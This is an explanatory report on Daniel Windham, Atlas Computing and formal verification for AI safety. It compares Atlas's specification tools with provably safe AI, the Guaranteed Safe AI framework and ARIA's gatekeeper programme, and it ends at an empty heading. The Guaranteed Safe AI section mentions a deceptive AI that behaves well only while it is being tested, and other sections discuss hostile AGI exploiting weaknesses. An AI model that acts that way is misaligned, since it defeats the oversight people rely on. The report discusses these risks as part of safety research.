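# Daniel Windham, Atlas Computing and the debate over provably safe AI

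## Who Daniel Windham is and what a formal guarantee means

Daniel Windham is a software developer and the chief technology officer of Atlas Computing, a small nonprofit that formed in October 2023 with Evan Miyazono as chief executive. Atlas promotes formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification for every possible input. A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the system must or must not do. Researchers have verified programs this way since the early 1970s, but the work is slow and few programs have been verified. Atlas wants AI to reduce this work by helping people write and check specifications. Larger research programmes seek mathematical guarantees about how powerful AI systems themselves behave, and people who work on AI safety disagree about whether such guarantees are possible.

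### Windham's work

Most of the public information about Windham's career comes from *Daniel Windham*, a short profile on the website of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that funds Atlas. According to the profile, which gives no years, Windham worked on programming environments and human-computer interaction at the document-software company Coda, at Y Combinator Research and at the MIT Media Lab. Windham then co-led software development and usability for STITCHES, a set of tools from the US defence research agency DARPA for connecting military systems.

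The Media Lab work concerned displays that people can touch. *Materiable* (Nakagaki, Vink and colleagues, 2016), which lists Windham as one of seven authors, describes shape-changing surfaces that imitate the properties of a material when someone presses on them. On a personal web page, *Daniel Windham as of May 2016*, Windham (2016) called the software of the day "fragile, messy, bloated, and incomprehensible" and wanted new ways to produce and understand it. The projects on that page include a tool that displays a Python program as it runs. The page predates Atlas by seven years, and only the name and the Media Lab work connect it to the Windham of Atlas, though the match is close.

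Military systems often hold the same information in incompatible formats, and STITCHES automatically generates the software that passes data from one system to another. DARPA (2020) described a demonstration in which it carried the messages between separate programs that sent up fighters to intercept cruise missiles. Defense Daily reported that Preston Dunlap, the Air Force's chief architect, compared it to Google Translate, except that STITCHES needs to produce each translation only once. It later became an Air Force programme. The Schmidt Sciences profile is the only source for Windham's part in it.

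In an April 2024 post, Atlas Computing listed two staff members, Miyazono and Windham, with Windham as "software lead". The Schmidt Sciences profile is the latest page to give Windham's title as chief technology officer. It is undated, but a banner for the organisation's 2025 impact report shows that this copy dates from 2025 or later. The wording matches an older Schmidt Sciences copy, so it may not have been checked since. The last dated mention of Windham at Atlas is from early 2025, when Miyazono (2025), in *Atlas Computing updates*, listed "Daniel" as due to attend a February meeting on safety-critical software by video. Miyazono's newsletters of April 2025, November 2025 and February 2026 named other colleagues but not Windham. This is weak evidence of a departure, because short bulletins about projects and travel omit people for many reasons. Whether Windham still holds the post in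 December 2026 is unconfirmed.

Windham has published very little alone, and the 2016 page is about software in general. The public case for Atlas's approach comes from Miyazono or from Atlas as an organisation. Windham was one of Atlas's two staff members when it first set out that case, and he may well agree with all of it, but this report attributes the arguments to the people and organisations that signed them.

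### Specification, program, proof and checker

Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* defines formally verified software as having three parts: a program, a specification that lists goals and constraints, and a proof that the program meets the specification. Engineers check the proof with a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that verifies each step.

The specification has to be exact enough to settle whether any given output satisfies it. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, Hillel Wayne, a specialist in formal specification, explains that "return the list sorted" is too loose because it leaves open what the list contains and which order counts as sorted. Wayne's replacement for lists of integers is that, for any two positions i and j, if i < j, then the number at position i is less than or equal to the number at position j. In some proof tools, the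 programmer writes this as a separate theorem about the program. In others, it goes into the code as a condition that must hold when the function returns, or into the function's type, so that the function can only return a sorted list.

Testing cannot establish such a condition, because a tester can run the program on only some of the infinitely many possible lists. A proof can cover all of them because it is based on how the program works. Insertion sort, for example, builds its output by inserting the input's numbers one at a time. When the output holds a single number, it is in order. If the output holds k numbers in order, the program places the next number after all the smaller ones and before all the larger ones, so the output is still in order with k + 1 numbers. The same step applies at k + 1, k + 2 and so on, so this method, called induction, covers lists of every length.

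A mathematician would accept that argument as it stands, but the user of a proof assistant has to spell out everything, including rules as basic as a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c. This detail matters because even that rule can fail. Integers in the programming language C++ have a largest value. Adding −1 to it and then adding 1 gives the largest value back, but adding 1 first goes over the limit, and the language does not define the result. A proof that took the rule for granted could therefore be wrong about a real C++ program. People often miss slips of this kind, and Wayne reports having read estimates that about a fifth of published mathematical proofs contain errors.

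Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. No general procedure can decide whether any given program meets any given specification, so for decades specialists wrote most proofs by hand and used solvers for some of the easier steps. The proof assistant checks a proof mechanically by comparing each step with fixed rules, so it doesn't matter whether an expert or an untrusted AI model wrote the proof. Much of the method's appeal for AI safety is that people could accept the work of a system they do not understand, as long as it came with a proof that passed the checker.

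According to *Formal Methods in Industry* (2024), a survey of the field, a proof shows conclusively that a system is correct, but only with respect to its specification and at the level of abstraction at which its builders present it. A proof about a program's source code, for instance, does not cover a faulty memory chip or an error by the compiler that translates the code into machine instructions, unless someone has modelled those too.

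### A correct proof of the wrong thing

Suppose a client asks for a sorting program and the developer specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. The input is [3, 1, 2].

A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because Wayne's condition restricts pairs of positions and an empty list has no pairs. The proof takes one line and covers every possible input, and any proof assistant will accept it. A program that always returns [1, 1, 1] also meets the specification, since 1 is less than or equal to 1.

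The developer can fix the specification by requiring the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Requiring only that the output be as long as the input rules out the empty list but still allows [1, 1, 1]. Adding the requirement that every number in the output occur in the input doesn't rule out [1, 1, 1] either, because 1 occurs in [3, 1, 2].

| Output for [3, 1, 2] | In ascending order? | Same elements, each as often? |
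|---|---|---|
| [ ] | yes | no |
| [1, 1, 1] | yes | no |
| [3, 1, 2] | no | yes |
| [1, 2, 3] | yes | yes |

The counting condition alone would accept a program that returns its input unchanged. Together, the two conditions allow exactly one output for any list of integers, because a given collection of integers has only one ascending order.

The proof correctly showed that the empty-list program always produces output in ascending order. The error was in the specification, which left out the client's wish to get the original numbers back, so the proof assistant could not detect it. Even the repaired specification may not capture everything the client wants. It sets no time limit, so a program that takes a century to finish can pass. And if the client wants to sort customer records by age, a specification that covers only the order of the ages and the set of records allows two customers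 aged forty to come out in either order, which may or may not matter.

Validation means checking that a specification says what people actually want, and it is separate from verification. According to *10 Misconceptions about Formal Methods*, verification shows that software meets its specification, but the client decides whether the software is correct. Sceptics often argue from this that proofs are of little use until clients have settled on what they want, which may take many rounds of trial and error. Wayne partly agrees but replies that some wishes are known in advance. No client wants software that crashes at random or has security holes, and developers can prove that particular faults are absent while everything else is still changing.

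Wayne sees a deeper difficulty in turning human concepts into mathematics at all. Someone who wants a program to tell parks from birds can show another person pictures of each, but the pictures don't define the difference. Requirements that sound purely technical have the same problem on a smaller scale. "All messages are logged" doesn't specify whether a message that never reaches the system counts, whether the system may log a message twice or remove it later, or what should happen if the server fails halfway through. Somebody has to ask the people who want the system. Atlas has chosen to build tools for this step, which may explain why its technology chief has a background in usability.

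### Verified systems and what they cost

A few substantial systems show that the method works outside textbooks. CompCert is a verified compiler for the programming language C, and Wayne sums up its specification as a promise that it will never miscompile. An engineer who has proved something about a C program can rely on it remaining true after CompCert compiles the program, which closes one of the gaps described above. The seL4 microkernel, another of Atlas's examples, is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. A flaw there could undermine everything that runs on top of it.

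DARPA's HACMS project applied formal methods to an autonomous aircraft. According to Atlas, the verified system kept the aircraft secure against a team of hired attackers who had physical access to it. One of them said that if engineers fully deployed the HACMS technology, it might be hard even to imagine a way to attempt a break-in. Atlas advocates the method and chose the quotation, but surviving a determined attack is better evidence than a proof alone, because attackers can look for whatever the specification left out.

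Wayne notes that many of the recent successes have come where it is obvious how to express formally what people want. A compiler is a good example, since its input and output are already in formal languages.

Atlas cites an estimate that formally verified code in one project cost roughly twice as much as a comparable unverified system. Wayne gives a less encouraging example: Microsoft's IronFleet project took 3.7 person-years to produce 5,000 lines of verified code, or about four lines a day. Each figure comes from a single project, so neither shows what verification takes in general. Wayne also points out that teams can reach low bug rates without formal proofs. Those using Cleanroom, a method that relies on documentation and intensive code review, have got below one bug per thousand lines. Wayne concludes that full verification of code is a waste of money for most of the industry.

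That judgement predates AI systems that can do much of the proving, and the trade-off is changing. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project in which the verification company and its partner Math, Inc. set out to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel's code for WireGuard, a tool for encrypted connections, on a schedule that Galois called infeasible by hand. At IronFleet's pace, that would take one person most of a year. It would probably take longer, because the IronFleet team, unlike the kernel's developers, wrote in a language designed for verification. The need for verification is growing too. Ammann (2026), in a programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), writes that AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to produce in months, while the ability to verify it has lagged behind.

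### From code to the world

Few people in this debate object to verifying more software. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who argues against relying on proofs for AI safety in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, broadly favours using AI to build verified tools, but denies that this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. One of his reasons is that developers who built only verified software instead of generally capable AI could not compete commercially.

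The dispute is about the next step, from code to the behaviour of powerful AI in the world. Three programmes aim to take that step in some form: the "provably safe AI" of Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, and ARIA's Safeguarded AI. To the objection that software in general can't be verified, Omohundro replies in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that it doesn't need to be, because engineers can design their systems from the start so that proofs about them are possible. That is a good answer for code, but although two short conditions are enough to specify sorting, nobody has written anything comparable for "do not harm people". A proof that a system meets that requirement would also need a mathematical description of the people and their surroundings, accurate enough that what holds in the description also holds in the world.

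## Atlas's proposal: AI drafts the specification and people check it

Atlas wants people to decide what a program should do and AI to do most of the rest, including the first draft of the specification. Most people can't read formal logic, so they need another way to check whether a draft matches what they meant.

### The workflow

In its April 2024 launch post, Atlas Computing proposes that a user start by stating requirements, including at least baseline safety conditions and, if possible, everything else they want. AI helps turn these into a formal specification. The user then examines the specification with "non-learned tools", ordinary programs that follow fixed rules. A separate system generates candidate programs, each with evidence that it meets the specification, and an automatic checker accepts or rejects them.

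Feng and Sergey (2026), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, give an example of what the questioning step could involve. Someone wants a program that finds the last position of a number in a sorted list and returns −1 if the number isn't there. The specification has two conditions. If the result is 0 or more, the number is at that position and nowhere after it. If the result is −1, the number is nowhere in the list.

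This specification has two errors that are easy to miss. A testing tool can find them by taking an input with a known correct answer, making small changes to the answer and checking whether the specification rejects each altered version. For an empty list the answer should be −1, but the specification also accepts −2, because neither condition covers results below −1. A program that returned −2 for every list could therefore have a valid proof that it meets the specification. In Lean, the specification also accepts 0 when the user searches an empty list for the number 0, since looking up a position that doesn't exist gives 0 by default. The user can fix both errors by requiring the result to be at least −1 and less than the length of the list.

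Atlas contrasts its approach with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles. A language model has to interpret and enforce those principles because they are loose, whereas a fixed program can enforce a formal specification. Later evidence supports not relying on AI for the questioning step. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written specifications for contest programming problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed its own specifications and approved 49 of the 191 that tests had shown to be wrong.

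Atlas also wants tools that help people compare specifications and spot unusual cases. In *Formally Scalable AI Oversight Through Specifications*, Miyazono raises the possibility of sorting all the states a program can reach into labelled clusters, so that a person could pick out the unintended ones without reading any logic. A good specification remains useful because the system can generate a new program from it if a component the program depends on changes.

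### Why Atlas expects defenders to gain

In its policy paper on formal verification, Atlas Computing warns that AI may become able to write patches and exploits at the same moment, which would favor attackers because patches take time to reach every machine. One common proposal is to pair an AI that finds flaws with another that fixes them, but Atlas Computing's *Sourcing owners for neglected AI risks* points out that attackers could use the flaw-finding AI as a powerful weapon. Verification avoids this problem because developers can prove that new software is free of bugs without knowing what the old bugs were.

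"Free of bugs" is too strong, since the proof covers only what the specification rules out. The tools can also help attackers. Feng and Sergey were looking for errors in specifications when their tests exposed a bug in a program that computed the running maximum of a list. The program started from 0, so it gave the wrong result if the first number was negative. An attacker could run the same kind of test on someone else's code. The defender gains an advantage only after the verified version has replaced the old one.

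Atlas also argues that partial success would be worthwhile, because the tools would help people review AI output faster even if the full system were never built. This is plausible, since a tool that finds a missing condition is useful even to a team that never attempts a proof.

Atlas also hoped that cheap verification would draw research away from risky general-purpose AI. There is little sign of that, and much of the progress that Atlas's plan relies on is coming from general-purpose AI. For example, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is surprisingly good at proofs, though it still needs a human to manage the project.

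### From the toolchain report to the Specification IDE

Atlas started with nearly $1 million, mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and from Protocol Labs, where Miyazono had led research. In 2024 it worked with the Topos Institute, a mathematical research organisation, on a roadmap of the tools the workflow would need. Garfield's *Design for Provably Safe AI with Evan Miyazono* lists the resulting report as *A Toolchain for AI-Assisted Code Specification, Synthesis and Verification*.

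Shaowei Lin of Topos presented the work in at least two talks. In *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis*, Lin promised simple demonstrations of what language models could already do, and preferred code that is correct by construction to code generated one token at a time by a model. In *Safety by Shared Synthesis*, Lin (2024) called the document "our report with Atlas Computing". Neither abstract lists the report's authors, so whether Windham was one of them is unconfirmed.

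The launch post also proposed a competition to forecast the toxicity of chemicals, modelled on CASP, the long-running contest to predict the shapes of proteins. Atlas wanted to show that a specification language could describe physical systems as well as code, and thought a list of measures of biological activity might serve. This part of its early plan came closest to the dispute over guarantees about the real world. But such a list would only state the requirement precisely. Checking whether a molecule met it would still depend on experiments or on a learned forecast, which can be wrong in ways that a proof can't.

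The competition seems not to have happened. In February 2024, two months before the launch post, Miyazono wrote that the proposal was "pretty much on the back burner for another month or two", but still listed getting it funded and finding someone to lead it among the year's top goals. The competition doesn't appear in the newsletters of 2025 and early 2026.

In March 2025 Miyazono announced a grant from Schmidt Sciences to prototype tools for generating and validating specifications. Atlas called the product the Specification IDE, after the integrated development environments in which programmers write and test code. Schmidt Sciences' profile of Windham describes it as an AI tool for "generating, reviewing, and validating formal specifications for computer code". Atlas would start with ordinary-language descriptions of cryptography and hoped to try the same framework on other kinds of policy.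 It hired Jason Gross for the ten months of the grant.

By April, according to Miyazono, Gross had left early to pursue more ambitious work on autoformalization, the use of AI to turn ordinary language into formal statements. Alexandre Rademaker had joined part-time, and Lin had returned briefly. Atlas also agreed with the Beneficial AI Foundation, another nonprofit, that Atlas would generate and validate specifications and the Foundation would verify that code met them. *July October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) reported that the Foundation was about to launch its main product, VeriLib, that autumn, but the announcement doesn't mention Atlas.

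Miyazono had promised demonstrations on Atlas's blog and GitHub, and monthly progress reports. No public demo, code or evaluation of the Specification IDE is known, and the newsletters of August 2025, November 2025 and February 2026 don't mention the tool. Atlas may have an unreleased prototype, but there is no public evidence of how well its version of the workflow performs.

### The change of strategy

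In August 2025 Atlas Computing announced "a new take on our strategy". It would list the most important neglected problems related to powerful AI and make it easy for specialists to take them on, whether in start-ups, AI companies, nonprofits or government. Miyazono had also become a research fellow at Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up focused research organisations, which are teams formed to solve one technical problem. Miyazono thought the verification work made more sense at that scale and expected to do much of it there.

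Atlas published a list of possible new organisations in the autumn. By February 2026, Miyazono was raising money and recruiting "field strategists" to design them, and cybersecurity alone had about 20 candidate problems.

Work on specifications has continued in separate projects. Atlas's home page says Miyazono is designing a focused research organisation, in partnership with Convergent Research, for tools that generate and validate specifications. That is close to the purpose of the Schmidt Sciences grant. Gross went on to start Theorem Labs, whose *lf-lean* describes generators that produce specifications for whole families of tasks, so that checking more programs takes no extra human effort. Atlas instead wanted a person to examine each specification.

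Rademaker leads the technical side of CSLib, which is expressing the concepts of an undergraduate computer science degree in Lean, and has begun formalizing Amazon's library for arithmetic on very large numbers. Atlas also organised a 2025 conference on formal methods and AI, and its fundraising page lists another for June 2026.

### Whether specification is the bottleneck

Atlas's plan makes most sense if the main obstacle to verification is writing specifications rather than proving that programs meet them. When specialists wrote proofs by hand, proof was at least as large an obstacle. That has changed quickly. AI now produces machine-checked proofs of major mathematical results and does much of the proof work in some software projects. According to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), the effort of writing specifications is a fundamental limit on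 the use of verification in practice. In a keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, Kim (2026) called validation "the new bottleneck in AI".

Mike Dodds of Galois expects the same bottleneck but is less hopeful that anyone can remove it. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, he argues that outside a few domains nobody has written a precise, coherent specification because there probably isn't one to write. The exceptions are systems such as compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels. They have a clear boundary, their users agree on what should happen there, and the mathematics is fairly simple. Dodds predicts that if proofs become easy to produce, engineers will quickly verify all of these systems and then get stuck.

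The PDF format has been hard to specify formally, even though it has a maintained standard and many working reader programs. People blame the reader when a file won't open, so every reader tries to repair faulty files, each in its own way. Galois could not classify most of the files in one large collection as good or bad. It spent several years on a formal specification that matched neither what real readers do nor any agreed view of what they should do.

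Dodds has seen the same problem with clients. Some offer two slides as their specification, and others offer 7,000 pages of loosely structured prose. When asked whether the system should allow some unusual behaviour, they often reply that they have never thought about it. An AI tool could ask such questions faster and show the consequences of each answer, but the client would still have to choose.

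This is a serious objection to extracting complete specifications from old code or documents. It applies less to the more modest version in Atlas's launch post, where users state only baseline safety requirements. Dodds's own example of a useful specification is partial. The Rust programming language guarantees that a program won't make memory errors, whatever else it does. Dodds also notes that programming is another difficult way of saying what we want, and that good tools have made it available to hundreds of millions of people.

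### How well AI writes specifications

Success rates in recent studies range from under 9% to nearly 87%. The low figure comes from *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), a Loyola University Chicago study by Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues. TLA+, which Amazon and Microsoft use, is a language for describing systems in which many processes run at once. The high figure comes from *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026), which presents Microsoft's VeriSpecGen. The system splits a request into requirements, writes tests for each and repairs the part of the specification that fails.

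| Source | Who wrote the specifications | Task | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisharat and colleagues | 25 open-weight models | Describe a whole system in TLA+ | Parser, then model checker | 8.6% passed with the best prompting |
| Bisharat and colleagues | GPT-5 | The same | The same | 26.9% passed |
| *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* | VeriSpecGen | Specify short programs in Lean | The VERINA benchmark | 86.6% passed at the first attempt |
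| *Verus-SpecGym* | Three frontier models | Specify contest problems for Verus, a Rust verifier | Tests with valid and invalid cases | 51%, 58% and 78% passed |
| Feng and Sergey | People | Existing Lean benchmarks | Automated search for wrong outputs that the specification accepts | About 10% were too weak |

The 8.6% is an average over models of very different quality, some of them tiny. The best model, a small DeepSeek reasoning model, passed 14 of 26 tasks, or 53.8%. GPT-5 was tested only with the simplest style of prompt, under which every open-weight model scored zero. According to the study, those zeros were largely due to technical failures, such as files that the checker couldn't find. All the proprietary models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so its results are a poor guide to what current systems can do. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) have since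 assembled 403 specifications that pass the model checker, which should allow a better test.

In another respect, the TLA+ figure may be too generous. The model checker explores every state that a small version of the system can reach and looks for violations of the stated properties. It does not check whether those properties match the English description, so a specification whose properties are too weak can pass.

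VeriSpecGen had an easier task, because VERINA consists of short, self-contained problems. It also had more help, because it relied on reference implementations, which are programs already trusted to give the right answers. Someone who wants new software has no such program. The benchmark also contained errors. Feng and Sergey found that 13 of the 188 VERINA specifications they tested were too weak, including the one about the last position in a list. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that the company's AI prover showed 160 of the benchmark's 189 specifications to be correct and 23 to be false.

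Weak specifications were also the main problem that *Verus-SpecGym* found. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77% when the graders used only valid cases, but 58% when they added cases that a specification should reject. Contestants had devised many of these added cases to break each other's programs. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 59% to 51%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 82% to 78%.

People wrote the 292 specifications behind Feng and Sergey's 10% figure, so it is not an AI failure rate. The other 90% may also have flaws, because tests can't show that none remain. The result suggests that human review alone is not enough, and that cheap, non-learned tools of the kind Atlas asked for can catch errors that experts missed. Feng and Sergey's method works best when each input has one correct output. It needs changes for tasks with several acceptable answers, and someone still has to supply or confirm the intended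 answers for the test cases.

None of these results settles Dodds's objection, because the benchmarks measure how well AI translates a clear requirement into logic, not whether it can help people who haven't yet decided what they require. The benchmark problems come from people who had already decided what a right answer was, and *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) removed problems with incomplete descriptions from its test set.

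### Cryptography at Microsoft

The nearest working example of Atlas's division of labour is Microsoft's work on SymCrypt, the cryptographic library used in Windows and Azure. The company's 2026 paper, *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, describes complete proofs for two algorithms, SHA-3 and ML-KEM. The verified code already runs in preview builds of Windows.

AI agents help translate a public standard into Lean, keeping the same loops and steps so that a reviewer can compare the two line by line. The Lean version also runs as a program, so engineers can check it against the standard's official test cases to catch translation errors. They also prove that the Lean version has the mathematical properties it should have.

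Engineers write the production code in Rust as usual, and a tool called Aeneas converts it into a Lean model. Agents then write proofs that the model gives the same results as the specification for every valid input, and Lean checks each proof. A dashboard shows developers what has a proof and which assumptions remain, so a cryptographer can notice that a condition is too weak without opening Lean. People wrote and reviewed small models by hand for certain low-level operations that depend on the processor, and the proofs assume those models are accurate.

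Microsoft says that agents can dramatically speed up work that used to take specialists months. People now focus on reviewing the specification and the main theorems, much as Atlas proposed, although engineers rather than AI write the program. But Microsoft started from standards that cryptographers had already debated and agreed on. Dodds considers cryptography one of the domains naturally suited to formal specification, and Atlas chose it for its own prototype. Success in this domain is good evidence that people can check an AI-drafted specification when they have an authoritative text to compare it with, but most software has no such text.

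## Provably safe AI, Guaranteed Safe AI and ARIA's programme compared with Atlas

Atlas builds for people who want software they can trust. The three larger programmes start from the worry that people may soon create AI systems more capable than themselves and lose control of them. All three would rely on mathematical guarantees rather than testing alone, but they differ in how much of the world the mathematics has to describe.

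### Proof as the only path

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, think training AI to share human preferences is valuable but not enough, partly because malicious people can use openly released models. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they want designs that stay safe even against a hostile artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they expect will eventually surpass the best humans at tasks such as hacking.

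They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible. If people can prove that a system cannot cause a certain harm, greater intelligence won't help it cause that harm. Checking the proof takes little computation, and one checker that handles ordinary mathematics is only 300 lines of Python. The check gives the same result whether the AI that wrote the proof is friendly or hostile.

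Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that where no proof of safety exists, malicious AGIs will very likely find and exploit a weakness. They therefore conclude that proof is the only path. Other methods might produce a safe AI, but nobody could be highly confident beforehand that it was safe.

Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy a specification. George Necula proposed it in 1998, and its early uses covered simple properties, such as never confusing one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro think AI can now find proofs of much more demanding properties. Provably compliant hardware would enforce the scheme by running only code that has a suitable proof. The same rule would apply to machines that act in the physical world. If terrorists tried to spread an engineered virus, their DNA synthesiser and drones would not operate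 without proofs of safety.

Tegmark and Omohundro would use neural networks to discover knowledge and then turn that knowledge into ordinary code. They don't expect the powerful systems in this scheme to be neural networks themselves, because the inner workings of networks look too messy to verify. Suppose a network has learned from examples to add binary numbers. Researchers, probably with AI's help, would study it until they found the method it uses, such as carrying a 1 to the next column. They would write that method as a program, prove that the program works for all inputs and deploy it instead of the network. A language model contains far more than one such method, and Tegmark and Omohundro call this part of their vision controversial.

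They also list goals that are much easier to specify than "don't drive humanity extinct", such as making it impossible to enter a computer without valid credentials. Atlas's goals here are much the same. They would also leave the specification to people, with AI helping to check that nothing is missing. But Atlas presents its safeguards as a complement to other alignment methods, not as the only path, and its tools don't depend on a worldwide standard for chips.

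### How well AI writes verified programs

The plan requires AI to write verified software quickly and in large amounts. Tegmark helped to test this with a benchmark for vericoding, in which a model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, 2,334 for Rust programs and 7,141 in Lean. One task is to add two binary numbers. If both inputs consist of 0s and 1s, the output must also consist of 0s and 1s and represent the sum of the inputs.

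Together, nine models solved 82% of the tested tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if any one of them solved it. The best single model in each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively. Dafny and the Rust verifier pass many proof steps to automatic solvers, whereas in Lean the model has to build more of the proof itself. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the Lean code in the models' training data was mainly mathematics. Most tasks allowed only five attempts.

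The models were given every specification ready-made, so the scores don't measure whether AI can work out what people want. Some of the specifications were also faulty. In a sample of solved tasks, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that were poorly translated from another language. In those cases the model had solved a valid problem, but not the intended one. This supports Atlas's decision to work on specifications. Shaowei Lin, who co-wrote the benchmark, had earlier presented the Topos Institute's work with Atlas.

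Newer scores vary widely with the task and the setup. *AlgoVeri* (2026), which uses harder classical algorithms, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex solved 42.9% in Dafny but only 11.7% in Rust and in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a rerun of 423 of the original Lean tasks, in which GPT-5.4 came first with 24.6%. That score probably underestimates the model's ability, because the researchers had switched off its reasoning. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that a better method raised the score on the VERINA benchmark from 15% to 55% at small computing budgets.

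The highest scores date from October 2026, when *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* reported that AI agents without task-specific tools solved between 93 and 100 of 100 tasks from VeriSoftBench, a benchmark of proofs from software repositories. The full benchmark has 500 tasks, and they differ from vericoding tasks. Still, this is the only one of these tests to include models as recent as Claude Fable 5, and it suggests that proof is becoming a much smaller obstacle once a good specification exists. No one is known to have rerun the whole vericoding benchmark with late-2026 models.

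### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

In 2024 Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) with 15 other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It describes a wider family of approaches that includes provably safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that testing can uncover dangerous behaviour but can't rule it out. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive system might also recognise a test and behave well only during the test.

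The authors compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. They want developers of sufficiently dangerous AI to show quantitatively that their systems meet a similarly demanding standard.

A Guaranteed Safe AI (GSAI) system has three components besides the AI itself. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model, and others can check that certificate.

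Each component can be stronger or weaker. A world model may be a single description or a set of them, and it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Ideally it is a sound overapproximation, a simplified model that includes every behaviour the real system could show. A specification may define harm for one setting, such as a power grid, or try to define it in general, which is much harder. Developers can combine several specifications if they don't trust any single one.

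The strongest guarantee a verifier can give is a proof that the AI will always meet the specification. A weaker guarantee is a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation. The weakest of the three is an estimate of that limit that is sure to become accurate only as the verifier uses more and more computing power.

Suppose an AI controller runs a power grid, and the specification allows at most a one-in-a-million probability of a blackout on any given day. Engineers are unsure how faults arise, so they write three models and require the controller to meet that limit under all of them. In symbols, the largest value of P_m(blackout) over the models m must be no more than 1/1,000,000. The table gives invented results for two controllers, in blackouts per million days.

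| Model | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Power lines fail independently | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Storms bring down neighbouring lines together | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Solar power drops just as demand peaks | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Average of the three | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Worst of the three | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Controller A fails, even though its average is below the limit, because the test uses the result from the worst model. Controller B keeps more power in reserve and passes. As long as one of the three models is accurate, B will cause a blackout on at most 0.8 days in a million, or about once in 3,400 years. The engineers don't need to know which model is right or how likely each one is.

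A verifier often can't calculate such figures exactly, so it proves an upper limit instead. If it can prove that B's worst result is no higher than 0.9, B passes. If the best limit it can prove is 1.2, B gets no certificate, even though it meets the specification.

The guarantee holds only relative to the models, and none of the three includes hackers who shut down several substations at once. If such attacks cause blackouts on 5 days in a million, the true risk is at least five times the limit, even though the proof is correct. The engineers could add a fourth model that includes attacks, but the stronger guarantee would be harder to obtain, and B might no longer pass.

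### ARIA's original programme

David Dalrymple, the first author of the GSAI paper, had been working towards this idea for years. In December 2022, writing as davidad, Dalrymple proposed in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* that a powerful AI be split into parts that people could inspect. Some parts would learn a model of the world or ask people what they want, others would plan within that model, and others would act. The parts that asked people about their wishes would also look for outcomes that satisfied the formal statement of those wishes but that people would strongly dislike.

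Dalrymple then turned the proposal into a £59 million programme at ARIA. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) centres the programme on a "gatekeeper", an AI that works out the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keeps that AI within agreed limits. General-purpose models would help to write the world model and search for proofs. Human experts would audit the model, and a simple program would check the proofs.

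The programme had three technical areas, and Dalrymple matched each to a common doubt. The scaffolding area would build a language and software for models, specifications and proofs, to answer people who thought nobody could formally specify safety in the real world. The machine learning area would produce controllers that were both verifiable and better than existing ones, because sceptics expected provable safety to reduce performance too much. The applications area had to show that organisations would use the results. Dalrymple thought success in any one area would make the programme worthwhile.

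One example specification limits the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unhurt if the AI had done nothing. Under a similar rule for the power grid, a blackout that would have happened anyway would not violate the rule. Dalrymple also wanted a backup controller to take over whenever the system couldn't verify the main one. The backup might perform less well, but its guarantees would be stronger and hold in more situations.

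The test cases were cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes. Dalrymple suggested electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks, and looked for problems that scientists already understood in principle but that were too complex for existing methods. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would work on applications. One of ARIA's teams, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

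Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would eventually persuade rival developers to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees. In a simplified game-theory model, an agreement to do this becomes rational if the safer route takes less than 15 years and yields enough economic value along the way. Dalrymple put the minimum at about 5% of what unrestricted AI could produce.

### What ARIA changed and why

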